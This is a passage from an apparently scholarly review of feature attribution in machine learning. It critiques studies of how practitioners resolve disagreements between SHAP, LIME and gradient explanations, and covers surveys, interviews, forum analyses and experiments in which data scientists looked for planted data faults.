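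Rankings can also be steadier than scores. Patel replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands and explained the same model's predictions again. In all six versions of the test, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than it usually varies between runs. The ranking of features hardly changed, with a typical correlation above 0.979. This is a good reason to compare rankings rather than scores within one method, but it doesn't imply that two methods should produce the same ranking.

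A better defence is that a shared ranking helps a careful user check whether a result depends on the choice of method. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) take this view in *XALIGN*. Their software displays two versions of SHAP, LIME and rules extracted from the model side by side. On German Credit, all three attribution methods linked savings of under 100 marks to a bad credit risk, and the rules supported this. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues regard such agreement as evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but not as evidence that the model is correct or fair.

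How strongly the agreement supports a result depends on how the methods differ. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses Jonah Schupbach's account of why scientists trust a result more when they obtain it by different means. On this account, each new method should be able to rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones left open. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, one possible cause was some living force in the pollen. Seeing inorganic particles move the same way ruled that out, but seeing a second kind of pollen do so would not have.

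By this standard, a match between LIME and KernelSHAP rules out some errors, such as an unlucky sample in one of them, but not errors that they share. Both run the model on artificial inputs that may look nothing like real cases, and Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this to make a biased model look harmless under both methods. A gradient doesn't use such inputs, so adding one would make the check stricter. Freiesleben and König similarly say that someone might fool SHAP or LIME, but not every technique all the time.

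But methods different enough to make their agreement impressive also tend to measure different things, so their disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake. If the gradient and KernelSHAP had both ranked savings first for the loan applicant, an adviser could have called savings the most important feature without specifying the kind of importance. Because the two methods ranked different features first, the adviser has to specify which kind.

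## An experiment in which 25 people chose between conflicting explanations

After the interviews, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study of how people settle conflicts between two explanations. They showed 25 people pairs of charts, asked which chart they would rely on and why, and then asked how they handle such conflicts at work. Later papers cite the answers as evidence that practitioners have no principled way to choose.

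### The participants and the task

Thirteen participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and twelve were data scientists or machine learning engineers at three American technology and financial companies. Krishna and colleagues recruited them by emailing research groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning, and accepted only people with at least a year of experience as a data scientist. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work. People on such mailing lists probably know the methods better than most data scientists do.

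Twelve of the 25 participants had also been interviewed. Every interviewee worked in industry, so these twelve were probably the experiment's whole industry group, although Krishna and colleagues do not say so. If so, the two studies together cover 25 people from industry, not 37, and the industry group had spent half an hour talking about disagreement before they saw a chart.

The charts explained the predictions of a neural network trained on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants. The network used seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. It predicted the risk rating correctly in 73 percent of test cases. Krishna and colleagues picked this dataset because people can take in seven features at a glance.

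The experiment used fifteen prompts, one for each pair of the six methods, and each participant saw five. A prompt showed two bar charts for the same defendant, each labelled with the name of its method. Participants first rated how much the charts agreed, on a four-point scale. Anyone who did not answer "completely agree" then chose which explanation they would rely on, with "it depends" as a third option, and explained the choice in their own words.

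Before the prompts, participants saw an information page with a one-line summary of each method and a link to its paper. They were told that they did not need to understand the methods beyond these summaries. LIME, for instance, was described as "a locally linear approximation of the model", and integrated gradients as a modification of the gradient that satisfies two axioms. None of the summaries mentioned a baseline or explained what question the method answers.

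The page also told participants that a large positive score in any chart meant the feature had contributed greatly to the correct prediction, and that a large negative score meant it had been misleading. This is a fair rough description of a SHAP value but a poor one of a gradient. In the loan example, savings can correctly have a gradient of +0.5 and a KernelSHAP value of −0.5. A participant following the instructions would conclude that savings was helpful according to one chart and misleading according to the other. The instructions therefore presented answers to different questions as conflicting answers to the same question, before participants had a chance to choose an explanation by the question it answered.

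### Which methods people chose

In half of their answers, participants said the charts mostly disagreed. In 18 percent they said the charts completely disagreed, in 28 percent that they mostly agreed, and in 4 percent that they completely agreed. If all 25 people answered all five prompts, they gave 125 ratings, and about 120 of those led to the question of which explanation to rely on. In more than a quarter of those 120, the participant had said the charts mostly agreed.

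Krishna and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how they selected the defendants. In the main text, they report looking for high disagreement between the two methods, but in an appendix they report taking the defendant who "maximized the rank correlation" for each pair, which would give the closest agreement. They probably meant "minimized". With nearly 5,000 defendants to search, most pairs of methods would have ranked the seven features almost identically for at least one defendant, so if the researchers had maximized the correlation, participants would have been unlikely to report disagreement 68 percent of the time. This isn't conclusive, because two charts with the same ranking can still differ in sign. If the main text is right, the prompts were extreme cases, and people may choose differently when two charts differ only in the order of a couple of features.

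Participants chose one of the two methods in a prompt 62 percent of the time and answered "it depends" the other 38 percent. On average, then, they chose a given method in 31 percent of its comparisons. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of its comparisons and gradient times input in 7.0 percent. These percentages would fit 28 of 42 comparisons for KernelSHAP and 3 of 43 for gradient times input.

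Participants gave only about eight answers for each pair of methods, and all eight concerned the same defendant. KernelSHAP's lead therefore rests on five charts, and it might have been smaller with five different charts.

In one comparison, though, participants probably relied on what they knew or had heard about the methods rather than on the charts. Everyone who saw the gradient next to SmoothGrad thought that the two agreed, at least mostly, yet all those who then chose a method chose SmoothGrad. One participant wrote that SmoothGrad is "apparently more robust".

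Industry participants chose KernelSHAP in 80 percent of the comparisons that included it, and academics did so in 60 percent. Industry participants always chose KernelSHAP over the gradient, while academics were divided between KernelSHAP and neither. When the choice was between LIME and integrated gradients, half of the industry participants chose LIME and academics preferred neither. Each group gave perhaps four answers per pair, so one or two people could have produced the difference between the groups on either pair.

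### The reasons they gave

Krishna and colleagues sorted participants' written reasons for their choices into three main themes. In 33 percent of answers, the participant thought one method was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or the date of its paper. In 32 percent, one chart fitted the participant's intuition better. In 23 percent, the participant said LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. These are percentages of answers, not people, and one participant could have given the same reason several times.

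The reasons varied a great deal with the method chosen:

| Method chosen | Most common reasons |
| --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | better for tabular data (36%), more familiar (25%), better method overall (14%) |
| LIME | better for tabular data (54%), more familiar or easier to interpret (15%) |
| SmoothGrad | something in the chart itself (58%), newer or better paper (33%) |
| Integrated gradients | better paper (86%) |

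About three-quarters of the reasons people gave for choosing KernelSHAP would have applied equally well to any chart it produced, as would most of the reasons for choosing LIME and integrated gradients. People who chose these methods had mostly made up their minds about them before the experiment.

A paper's date is a poor reason to choose its method, even for someone who prefers recent work. Krishna and colleagues cite papers from 2017 for four of the six methods (KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input), from 2016 for LIME and from 2014 for the gradient. A preference for recent work could not separate the four, and gradient times input, one of the newest, was the least popular. Several participants also relied on the integrated gradients paper's own report that the method improves on earlier ones, but a paper that introduces a method can be expected to show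 it at its best.

Theory can be a good reason to choose one explanation over another if it bears on what the person wants to know. One participant had "no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally". This is accurate, and it would be a good reason to reject the gradient for someone interested in large changes to a feature, but the participant had not stated a question that would make it a drawback. Another found integrated gradients "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad because of its axioms. The information page mentioned axioms only for integrated gradients, so it may have suggested that answer. The sensitivity axiom is also relevant only to someone who wants to explain a difference from a baseline.

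Participants who went by intuition compared the charts with their own idea of what leads to crime. One from industry favoured the gradient because it gave positive scores to reoffending within two years, prior crimes and length of stay, which "seem intuitively relevant for predicting recidivism". But the network was predicting a commercial algorithm's rating, not recidivism. The algorithm could not have used whether someone later reoffended, because that is what its rating is supposed to forecast. A chart that gave this feature little weight might therefore have been more faithful.

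An academic participant was frank about the weakness of this approach, choosing KernelSHAP because it "better aligns with my guess" while adding that the guess might be wrong. Another noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. Someone checking the model for discrimination would want to investigate such a chart, and would lose the warning by discarding it as implausible. (Fit with intuition can sometimes be good evidence, as observations of data scientists using SHAP help to show.)

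The boundaries between the themes are loose. Krishna and colleagues classify the remark that gradient explanations are unstable as a theoretical reason, but in their breakdown by method they classify a very similar remark about SmoothGrad as a reason based on the chart. An academic's comment that SmoothGrad seems to be for images and "not tabular tasks" appears under theory, although it is about the type of data.

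This makes the comparison between academics and industry hard to trust:

| Reason | Academic | Industry | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory or publication | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| Fit with intuition | 40% | 26% | 32% |
| Suits tabular data | 7.5% | 26% | 23% |

The first two rows are consistent with the groups giving roughly equal numbers of answers. In the third row, equal groups would give an overall figure of about 17 percent, and industry participants would have had to supply more than four-fifths of the answers to bring it to 23 percent. The reasons given for each method support the higher figure, with 10 mentions of tabular data for KernelSHAP and 7 for LIME out of about 75 choices. The split therefore probably counts some academics who mentioned tabular data under another heading. Academics may still have relied more often on intuition, and people in industry on a method's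 credentials, but the difference amounts to a handful of answers from 25 people.

### Whether LIME and SHAP suit tabular data

The argument from tabular data could apply to only eight of the fifteen pairs, those that paired LIME or KernelSHAP with a gradient-based method, so it was more influential in those pairs than the 23 percent suggests. It also looks more like a technical judgement than the other two themes, because some methods are unsuitable for some data.

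Sex has only two values in this dataset, which a neural network treats as numbers, say 0 and 1. The gradient measures how the prediction would respond to a slight increase from 0, although no defendant has a value between 0 and 1. If the network's output is flat near 0 and near 1 but rises steeply in between, the gradient will be close to zero for everyone, even though switching from 0 to 1 changes the prediction completely. LIME and KernelSHAP make the switch and would detect the effect, so a participant could reasonably have preferred them.

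For a continuous feature, however, a method that only switches features on and off can miss the feature's effect. Han and colleagues give the example of a model whose output rises and falls like a wave. If the output is the same at the feature's actual value as at zero, switching the feature off changes nothing, though the gradient could still detect the effect.

Their recommendations, applied to the seven COMPAS features, pull in different directions:

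| Feature | Type | Suitable methods among the six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age, length of stay | continuous | gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Sex, type of charge, reoffended within two years | yes or no | LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Number of prior crimes | count | none |
| Race | six categories | none, unless recoded as yes or no |

No method suits the whole table, and Han and colleagues do not explain what to do with a mixture. The participants could not have followed these recommendations, because Han and colleagues wrote them in response to the experiment.

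Han and colleagues' experiments also show that "tabular" is the wrong category. Both of their datasets are tables with only continuous features. They fitted a logistic regression to one of them, which has 9,871 home equity loan applications and 24 features. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the model's coefficients, but LIME and KernelSHAP did not. Anyone who accepts their standard would therefore have to use a gradient on this table.

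Participants may have come to prefer LIME and SHAP because data scientists often fit random forests and other collections of decision trees to tabular data. The output of a tree is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't help explain a prediction. LIME and SHAP only require running the model, and one participant liked them because they "can work with black box" models. This is a good reason to choose them over gradient methods for a random forest, but the model in this experiment was a neural network, for which all six methods work.

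The quoted answers contain none of these arguments. "I use LIME for structured data" describes a habit, and "SHAP is more commonly used [than Vanilla Gradient] for tabular data" describes a convention. The convention has some technical basis, which the people who follow it may have learned once and left out of a short answer. But following it leads to the same choice of method for an applicant who wants to know what to change and a loan officer who wants to know what made up the score, because both have tabular data.

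### The people who answered "it depends"

Participants who declined to pick a method gave very different reasons. Krishna and colleagues list six, each with a sample quotation, but do not report how common each was.

Some participants were unsure which method to trust. Others rejected both explanations, and the one quoted did so because neither matched their intuition. Participants who picked the more plausible chart had applied the same test.

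A third group wanted more information, such as the model's final prediction and the defendant's feature values. The charts listed the features and their scores but, judging by this request, not the values. Without them, participants couldn't tell whether prior crimes should push the prediction towards high risk, because the defendant might have had none or twenty. Those who went by intuition were therefore judging what matters for defendants in general.

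Some participants would have asked a domain expert. An expert on criminal justice could say which features ought to predict reoffending, but would have no special knowledge of which features this network used. Asking one is therefore likely to improve the plausibility of the chosen explanation more than its faithfulness. Experts could help more by saying what a judge or a defendant needs to know, which would supply the missing question that the explanation should answer.

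Others would have combined the two charts, which is a reasonable cross-check. One participant planned to ignore the odd result for age and keep what the charts agreed on, that length of stay and race both counted against the prediction.

The sixth reason was that the choice depends on the use. One participant said that "The two methods have different interpretations" and that the choice depended on whether one wanted a comparison with some baseline or an understanding of the model's immediate local behaviour. The same distinction separates KernelSHAP and integrated gradients from the gradient in the loan example. This participant was choosing by question and treated neither chart as a mistake. The summaries on the information page did not mention baselines, so the participant must have learned about them elsewhere, perhaps from the linked papers.

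The prompts did not say what the explanations were for, so "it depends" was also the best answer for anyone who chooses an explanation based on the question it needs to address. The 38 percent who said this include both people who understood why there was no single answer and people who did not know how to choose, so the figure does not show how many followed the advice.

### How the design shaped the answers

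Participants had to say which explanation they would "rely on" without being told what they would use it for. They might have been advising the defendant, auditing the algorithm for racial bias or debugging the network, and these tasks call for different methods. People who always start from a purpose at work were not given one here, though participants could have invented a purpose or asked for one, and at least one person did. The reasons participants gave are therefore some evidence that most people do not think of purpose unprompted, but only weak evidence about what they do when they have a real task.

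Participants saw the method names, so reputation could have influenced their choices. Showing the names is realistic, since data scientists know which method they are running, but it makes the results hard to interpret. Someone who liked the look of the KernelSHAP chart may have cited its theory because that sounded more respectable. Hiding the names from half of the participants would have separated the effect of reputation from that of the charts' appearance. If those participants still chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of its comparisons, the charts must have been responsible.

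Krishna and colleagues also asked participants to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk. This removes one of the main reasons for using an explanation, to find out whether to trust the prediction. It also favours plausible charts, because it is natural to assume that a correct prediction was based on sensible features, even though the same feature can make a model right about one defendant and wrong about the next.

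A small change to the experiment would have tested the advice directly. Half of the participants could have been asked to tell a defendant which changes would lower the predicted risk, and the other half to explain why the defendant's score was above average. If people choose the method that suits the question, the first group should favour the gradient more often than the second, at least for features that a person can change slightly. If they choose a method for its reputation, both groups should choose KernelSHAP equally often.

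### What they do about conflicts at work

The final part of the study avoids some of these problems, because people have actual purposes at work. Of the 20 participants who had used explanation methods, one declined to answer because they were not a practitioner. The other 19 came from industry and academia. Fourteen used LIME, 14 used SHAP and 13 used a gradient-based method. Sixteen worked with tables, 11 with images, 6 with text and 1 with audio.

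Nine of the 19 said they preferred both LIME and SHAP, and another three preferred LIME alone. They said these methods are easy to implement and understand, and have standard software. One person preferred LIME because other methods don't necessarily capture "what I actually want to know about the local behavior". This is the only other remark quoted in the study that bases the choice of method on what the person wanted to know. That reason was relevant, although a gradient would be more local than what LIME's standard software computes.

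Fourteen of the 19 had noticed explanations disagreeing in their daily work. Of the five who had not, three said that they hadn't really paid attention to the issue. Krishna and colleagues then asked the 14 how they resolve disagreements:

| Answer | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal rules or preferences | 7 | 50% |
| Unsure, or do not resolve them | 5 | 36% |
| Measure faithfulness | 2 | 14% |

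The first two rows together give the study's most striking figure, that 86 percent of responses showed people either using arbitrary heuristics or not knowing what to do. That is 12 of 14 people. The 14 were not a random sample of everyone who encounters disagreement, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 96 percent.

"Arbitrary" is also too harsh for some of the seven. They considered how well grounded a method's theory is, how recent it is, how easy it is to implement and understand, and how well its software is documented. Good documentation helps people avoid wrong settings, which cause some disagreements, even though it has nothing to do with what a method measures. One person used "rules of thumb based on results in research papers", which might include advice about which method suits which purpose. Another answered that data scientists resolve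 disagreements by "picking their favorite algorithm", which might describe colleagues as much as the respondent.

The five in the second row are the clearest sign that the advice had not reached people or had not helped them. One wrote that "there is no clear answer to me" and hoped that researchers would provide guidance. But Krishna and colleagues group people like this with any who leave disagreements unresolved. Leaving a disagreement unresolved can be sensible, because someone who reports both charts and explains what each measures has no conflict to resolve.

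Two people turned to faithfulness measures, although one said only that they "might try" this. Measuring faithfulness is more systematic than picking a favourite and can expose a wrong attribution. Practitioners still need to decide what question the explanation should answer, because the choice of measure can determine which attribution scores best, as it did in Han and colleagues' benchmark tests.

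None of the three categories describes people who choose according to what they want to know. These answers are better evidence that practitioners don't follow the advice than the choices between charts are, because participants chose between the charts without the purposes they have in their own work. But the answers were short and came at the end of a questionnaire, so a team that had adopted SHAP years ago to explain differences from the average customer might have said only that it favours SHAP.

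Later papers have repeated the result without these qualifications. Han and colleagues wrote in 2022 that practitioners lack a principled approach and resort to "ad hoc heuristics such as personal preference". In 2026, Patel still described practitioners as resolving disagreement with ad hoc heuristics. Both summarize what seven people wrote fairly, but are somewhat less accurate for the five who admitted having no answer and the two who would measure faithfulness.

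*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), a study of why equally accurate models can have different attributions, cites the experiment as showing that practitioners "cannot reliably resolve" disagreement. But Krishna and colleagues did not test reliability. None of the fifteen prompts had a correct answer, nor could they have had one without a purpose for the explanation, so nobody can say how often the participants chose well.

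## Surveys of why practitioners pick the methods they use

Many of the people who preferred KernelSHAP in Krishna and colleagues' experiment cited its familiarity or its reputation for tabular data. To learn how people come to use a method in the first place, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods. The survey asked about a recent project, including its goals, the methods used and the reasons for choosing them. Two sets of interviews and a study of programming forums also provide evidence about how people choose methods.

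### A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners

Moshkovitz and colleagues received 43 responses but excluded nine people who used only models simple enough to interpret directly. Only 6 of the remaining 34 worked in industry. Another 24 were in academia, 2 were at research institutes, 1 worked for a standards organisation and 1 gave no affiliation. The results therefore describe researchers more than practitioners.

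Feature attribution was the most common type of explanation, with 24 users. The next most common were explanations based on concepts (10) and on altered inputs, or counterfactuals (9). People could select several answers to each question, and they gave these reasons for choosing a particular method:

| Reason | People | Share of 34 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
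| Popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 | 29.4% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 8 | 23.5% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that availability and community norms guide the choice more than formal guarantees do. The results are consistent with that, but only eight more people cited ease than rigour. Even if the 34 respondents were a random sample, the true share citing ease could be anywhere from about 37 to 69 percent. Respondents also didn't rank their reasons, so someone who ticked "popular" may have cared more about something else. The nine people left out of the main results answered differently, with six of them citing rigorous research.

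Respondents also seem to have meant different things by popularity. The 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques, so no technique had more than nine mentions, and at least eight had only one. With mentions spread this widely, no single method could have been everyone's default. Some respondents probably meant that a method was popular in their own field or for their type of data.

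### The missing answer

None of the four reasons in the table is that the method fitted what the person wanted to know, so the survey cannot show how many people followed the advice to choose a method based on their question. The omission is surprising because Srinivas and Lakkaraju, two of the survey's researchers, had also worked on Han and colleagues' framework for choosing a method.

Some respondents may have written in that reason themselves, but Moshkovitz and colleagues do not say whether the survey allowed this. On a different question, about checking explanations, some respondents noted that their model was interpretable by design. The published table omits that answer, so it may omit other written comments too.

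The wording of the question is also a problem, because Moshkovitz and colleagues asked why people chose a specific method "within the chosen class". Someone might have chosen counterfactuals to tell rejected applicants what to change, then picked the counterfactual software with the best documentation. This person would count as choosing for convenience, despite having followed the advice at the more important step. Choosing for convenience is harder to excuse among users of feature attribution, because the gradient and KernelSHAP belong to the same class but answer different questions.

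Adding "it fits my question" to the list of reasons would not have helped much, because almost any user of feature attribution could honestly tick that box. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, records both the reasons for using each method and the question the method answers. For SHAP values of a single prediction, the reasons include that the method is state of the art and "very often used", and the question is "Why?" One could say that LIME, integrated gradients and the gradient answer that question too. It would be more informative to ask people to write down what they wanted to know, and then check whether their method calculates it.

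When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people about their goals, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to enhance trust, 18 wanted to debug or improve a model and 3 had to comply with regulations. At least four must have wanted both to understand data and to debug a model. Chen and colleagues would recommend conditional SHAP for understanding data and interventional SHAP for debugging. Comparing respondents' goals with their methods could have tested this advice, but the published results do not include that comparison. Enhancing trust is a different sort of goal, because a plausible chart can achieve it even if the chart is unfaithful to the model.

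Eight respondents said they had not known which method to choose, and nine had been unsure how to set its parameters. The second problem can be as serious as the first, because settings such as SHAP's baseline help determine which question the method answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues give LIME's neighbourhood as an example of a setting whose meaning is unclear.

Fifteen people (44.1 percent) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. To check correctness, 15 said they had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had used sanity checks and 12 had used a quantitative measure. Five had not checked but assumed their explanations were correct because they matched expectations, which is a judgement of plausibility. Another three had not checked and were not sure whether their explanations were correct.

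Twenty-six people nevertheless said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. At least seven of them must also have said they did not know how to check its quality, so the reported satisfaction is weak evidence that people had chosen well.

### Choosing by audience

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. These practitioners chose methods partly by who would read the explanation, which is closer to choosing by the question the explanation should answer. All were recruited through the researchers' own contacts and referrals and had at least two years' experience of machine learning projects.

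The data scientists in this group adapted their explanations to the audience. They might use LIME or SHAP for legal and technical readers, but they had no standard method for end users. One built custom dashboards for different audiences. Another used plots, rules and "what if" explanations to help customers make business decisions. "What if" explanations suit that purpose well because customers often need to know what would happen under different conditions, but Habiba and colleagues do not report whether the interviewee chose them for that reason.

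Choosing a method requires knowing what the audience wants to find out, as well as who they are. A lawyer and an engineer might both receive a SHAP chart, even though the lawyer wants to know whether the model uses an applicant's sex and the engineer wants to know how it responds to small changes.

Seven of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed complained that there was no standard approach to explainability, which left them to decide case by case. One data scientist described deciding by what was feasible and usable. The researchers do not report what the interviewees did when two methods disagreed.

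### Adding a second method

Some of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used a second method for purposes that could reveal disagreements. All 15 worked on language-processing software, about two-thirds of them in industry. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients.

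Dhaini and colleagues also report that every interviewee used SHAP, LIME or both. The two counts add up to 15, so this can be true only if nobody used both. In that case, nobody would have seen SHAP and LIME disagree, but the six who used gradient-based methods would have had a second attribution to compare. Alternatively, the 15 may be a count of mentions rather than people.

Interviewees who added other methods, such as scores based on a network's attention to each word, mostly did so to get a different type of explanation or to compare explanations. The first reason is close to choosing a method by the question it answers. Comparing explanations can reveal a conflict, but some interviewees found comparison difficult because there were no benchmarks. Han and colleagues' tests showed that a benchmark would not have been a neutral way to choose between explanations. Dhaini and colleagues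 do not report how anyone chose between conflicting results.

Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that their methods were not sufficient for their goals. This is consistent with the more positive answers in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, because a method can be helpful without being sufficient. It suggests that people keep using SHAP and LIME even when the methods don't fully meet their needs. The interviewees' complaints included slow calculations and explanations that clients could not understand, so a mismatch between method and question is only one possible reason for their dissatisfaction.

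### What people ask on programming forums

Forum questions reveal problems that people may not think to mention in an interview. In *Exploring the black box*, Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025) collected 999 questions about explainability posted on three Stack Exchange forums from 2015 to 2023. Of the roughly 740 questions tagged with a software package, 67.2 percent were tagged SHAP and 14.8 percent LIME.

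These shares are a poor measure of use. A confusing package generates more questions than a clear one, and the researchers could count only packages with their own tag, which excluded Captum, a popular package that includes integrated gradients. The researchers also traced which public code repositories used the packages, which is better evidence. New repositories used LIME more than the other packages until early 2019, when SHAP overtook it.

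Sayyadnejad and colleagues sorted a sample of 276 questions into 40 sub-topics, none of which is about choosing between attribution methods. About 38 percent of the questions were about troubleshooting. No sub-topic had more questions than plot styling, which had 24.

The closest group is "feature importance variability", with 18 questions. One was about why SHAP differed from the importance scores built into XGBoost, a package for training collections of decision trees. Those scores describe a whole model rather than one prediction, so the difference may not be a disagreement between two attributions of the same prediction. Other questions in the group were on different topics, such as how to read a graph of regression effects.

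Disagreement therefore seems to be a minor subject on these forums, although most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed said they often encountered it. One reason may be that Stack Overflow, the largest of the three forums, closes questions that invite opinions, such as which method is better. People may also be more likely to ask for help when software fails to run than when it produces two plausible charts.

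Sayyadnejad and colleagues suggest that people balance the depth of an explanation against ease of use, and want one versatile tool. They inferred this from the features of the popular packages and did not ask users, but their inference is consistent with the answers of the 18 survey respondents who cited ease of implementation or documentation.

### The case for keeping to a familiar method

Someone who knows a method well is less likely to misread it. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that people may draw the wrong conclusions if they do not understand what a method reveals. A team that uses SHAP every week has more chances to learn that SHAP scores are relative to a baseline. A team also could not learn every alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 recent conference papers on explainability, and 77 percent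 proposed a new method.

However, practitioners may not understand a method even if they are familiar with it. In the forum sample, 23 of the 276 questions were about how to calculate or interpret SHAP values, including how SHAP computes its "base value", the prediction it starts from.

Popular methods also tend to have better-tested software. Some people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had trouble with unmaintained packages. Help may also be easier to find for a popular package. On the forums, about 30 percent of SHAP questions had an accepted answer, with a median wait of 15 hours, compared with about 15 percent and 44 hours for LIME. Like good documentation, quick help can prevent errors, so ease of implementation is a more serious reason for choosing a method than it may sound.

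A third advantage is that reports remain comparable over time. Suppose a bank reports every quarter on what drives its loan scores. If it switched from KernelSHAP to the gradient, the employment score for the applicant in the loan example would fall from 2 to 0, even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed. The bank would also have to keep the same baseline. If it uses its current customers as the baseline, the baseline can shift gradually without anyone deciding to change it.

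Finally, with a fixed method, everyone gets an answer to the same question. Two rejected applicants can compare their explanations, and the bank cannot switch methods to find a chart that makes a decision look fairer. This guards against the selective use of explanations that *Why do explanations fail?* warns about, as long as the bank chooses the method before it sees the results.

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends SHAP as the default for a fraud detection system, but counterfactuals for people who want to reverse a decision against them and extracted rules for compliance documents. The same procedure had led to similar recommendations for a model of staff turnover, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence that the recommendations generalise. Both cases, however, used the same ratings of the methods and the same formulas for combining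 them, so similar results were likely. The stronger argument for the recommendations is that they match at least some methods to a purpose.

### The case against a default

A default method may not suit the user's question. KernelSHAP's attribution would direct the loan applicant's attention to employment, which would not help them raise their score next month. The bank could calculate this attribution correctly and consistently for every applicant and still mislead everyone who wanted advice.

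*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) argues that practitioners need more than a toolbox of techniques and should plan an explanation from intention to implementation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* also tells users to state their main objective first. Its warning about misreading a method supports both sides, because understanding a method includes knowing when it does not answer the question.

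A method's popularity is useful evidence only if enough of its users chose it for good reasons. If 16 people choose a method because it is popular, they make it more popular without adding new evidence that it works. Even a well-earned reputation may not apply to a new task. For example, SHAP could be popular because it helps developers debug models, but that would give a loan adviser little reason to think SHAP can show applicants what to change.

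Familiar explanations may also make people more confident than they should be. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for feature attribution and examines 3,735 instances of people working with AI. The explanations consistently increased analysts' confidence without improving their performance. Users' confidence in a standard method is therefore a poor reason to keep it, although the study does not show that another type of attribution would have worked better.

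For anyone concerned about disagreement, the most important objection to a default method is that it hides the disagreement. A team that runs only KernelSHAP on the loan example may tell customers that employment is "the most important feature" without realising that this depends on the question being asked. The team doesn't have to choose between two charts, but an applicant who acts on its single chart could still make the wrong decision.

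A team could compare its default with a different kind of method on a sample of cases at the start of a project, and again whenever people start using the explanations for a new purpose. Running several methods on every prediction would be slow and would lose some of the simplicity that makes a default attractive. For the loan model, comparing methods on a sample would reveal the conflict over employment. The bank could then keep KernelSHAP for explaining how the model arrived at an applicant's score, and run the model on altered inputs for applicants who want to know what to change.

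## Data scientists observed while using SHAP: expectations and trust

A team that uses SHAP by default still has to decide whether to believe each chart. Surveys and interviews rely on people's own accounts of how they decide, but in two studies researchers watched them at work. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and then surveyed 197. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 experts with 11 novices. Harmanpreet Kaur worked on both studies.

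Both studies observed people whose expectations conflicted with a single explanation. No participant saw rival attributions of the same prediction, so the studies don't show how people resolve a disagreement between methods. The same conflict between expectation and explanation occurs when someone looks at two charts and keeps the more plausible one.

### Four planted faults

Kaur and colleagues asked six data scientists which problems they commonly ran into, then built some of those problems into a dataset. They gave the dataset to 11 people at a large technology company, along with a trained model and charts from one of two tools. Five people used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The loan score is a GAM, with a bent line for employment and a straight one for savings. A GAM needs no separate attribution method,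 because people can read its curves directly.

The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10 percent of the high earners, Kaur and colleagues changed the recorded age to 38, the average. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values and produced a spike in the model's predictions at age 38. They also listed federal employees under three different names, included education twice in different forms, and grouped working hours into arbitrary bands.

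The master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021) repeated the exercise with ten data scientists at a bank. The data described applicants for home equity loans, and the false spike was at 78 months in a feature for the average age of an applicant's credit accounts.

| Planted fault | Noticed in Kaur and colleagues' study (of 11) | Noticed in Baghele's study (of 10) |
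| --- | --- | --- |
| False spike at the average value | 4 | 9 |
| Same feature included twice | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary bands | 3 | 1 |
| One category under three names | 1 | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues' participants noticed one planted fault each on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They still rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7.

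The age charts correctly showed that the model predicted higher incomes for people aged 38, but the data was faulty. One GAM user saw that 38 had the largest positive influence on income, was "not sure why", and concluded that it made sense. A SHAP user ran a statistical test whose result for age matched SHAP's and declared that all was good. But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so a matching result could not reveal the problem.

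The bank's data scientists may have been better at spotting the spike because they knew credit data. A spike at age 38 may also be easier to explain away, since people in mid-career often earn well, whereas nothing obvious happens to a borrower at 78 months. The other three faults mostly went unnoticed in both studies. Expectations can only catch a fault that makes a chart surprising, and a feature that appears twice just splits its importance between two bars of ordinary length.

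Data scientists who noticed a fault did not always act on it, either. One of Baghele's participants called the spike interesting and wondered why it was there, then rated the explanation 7 out of 7 for reasonableness.

### Charts with the feature names rearranged

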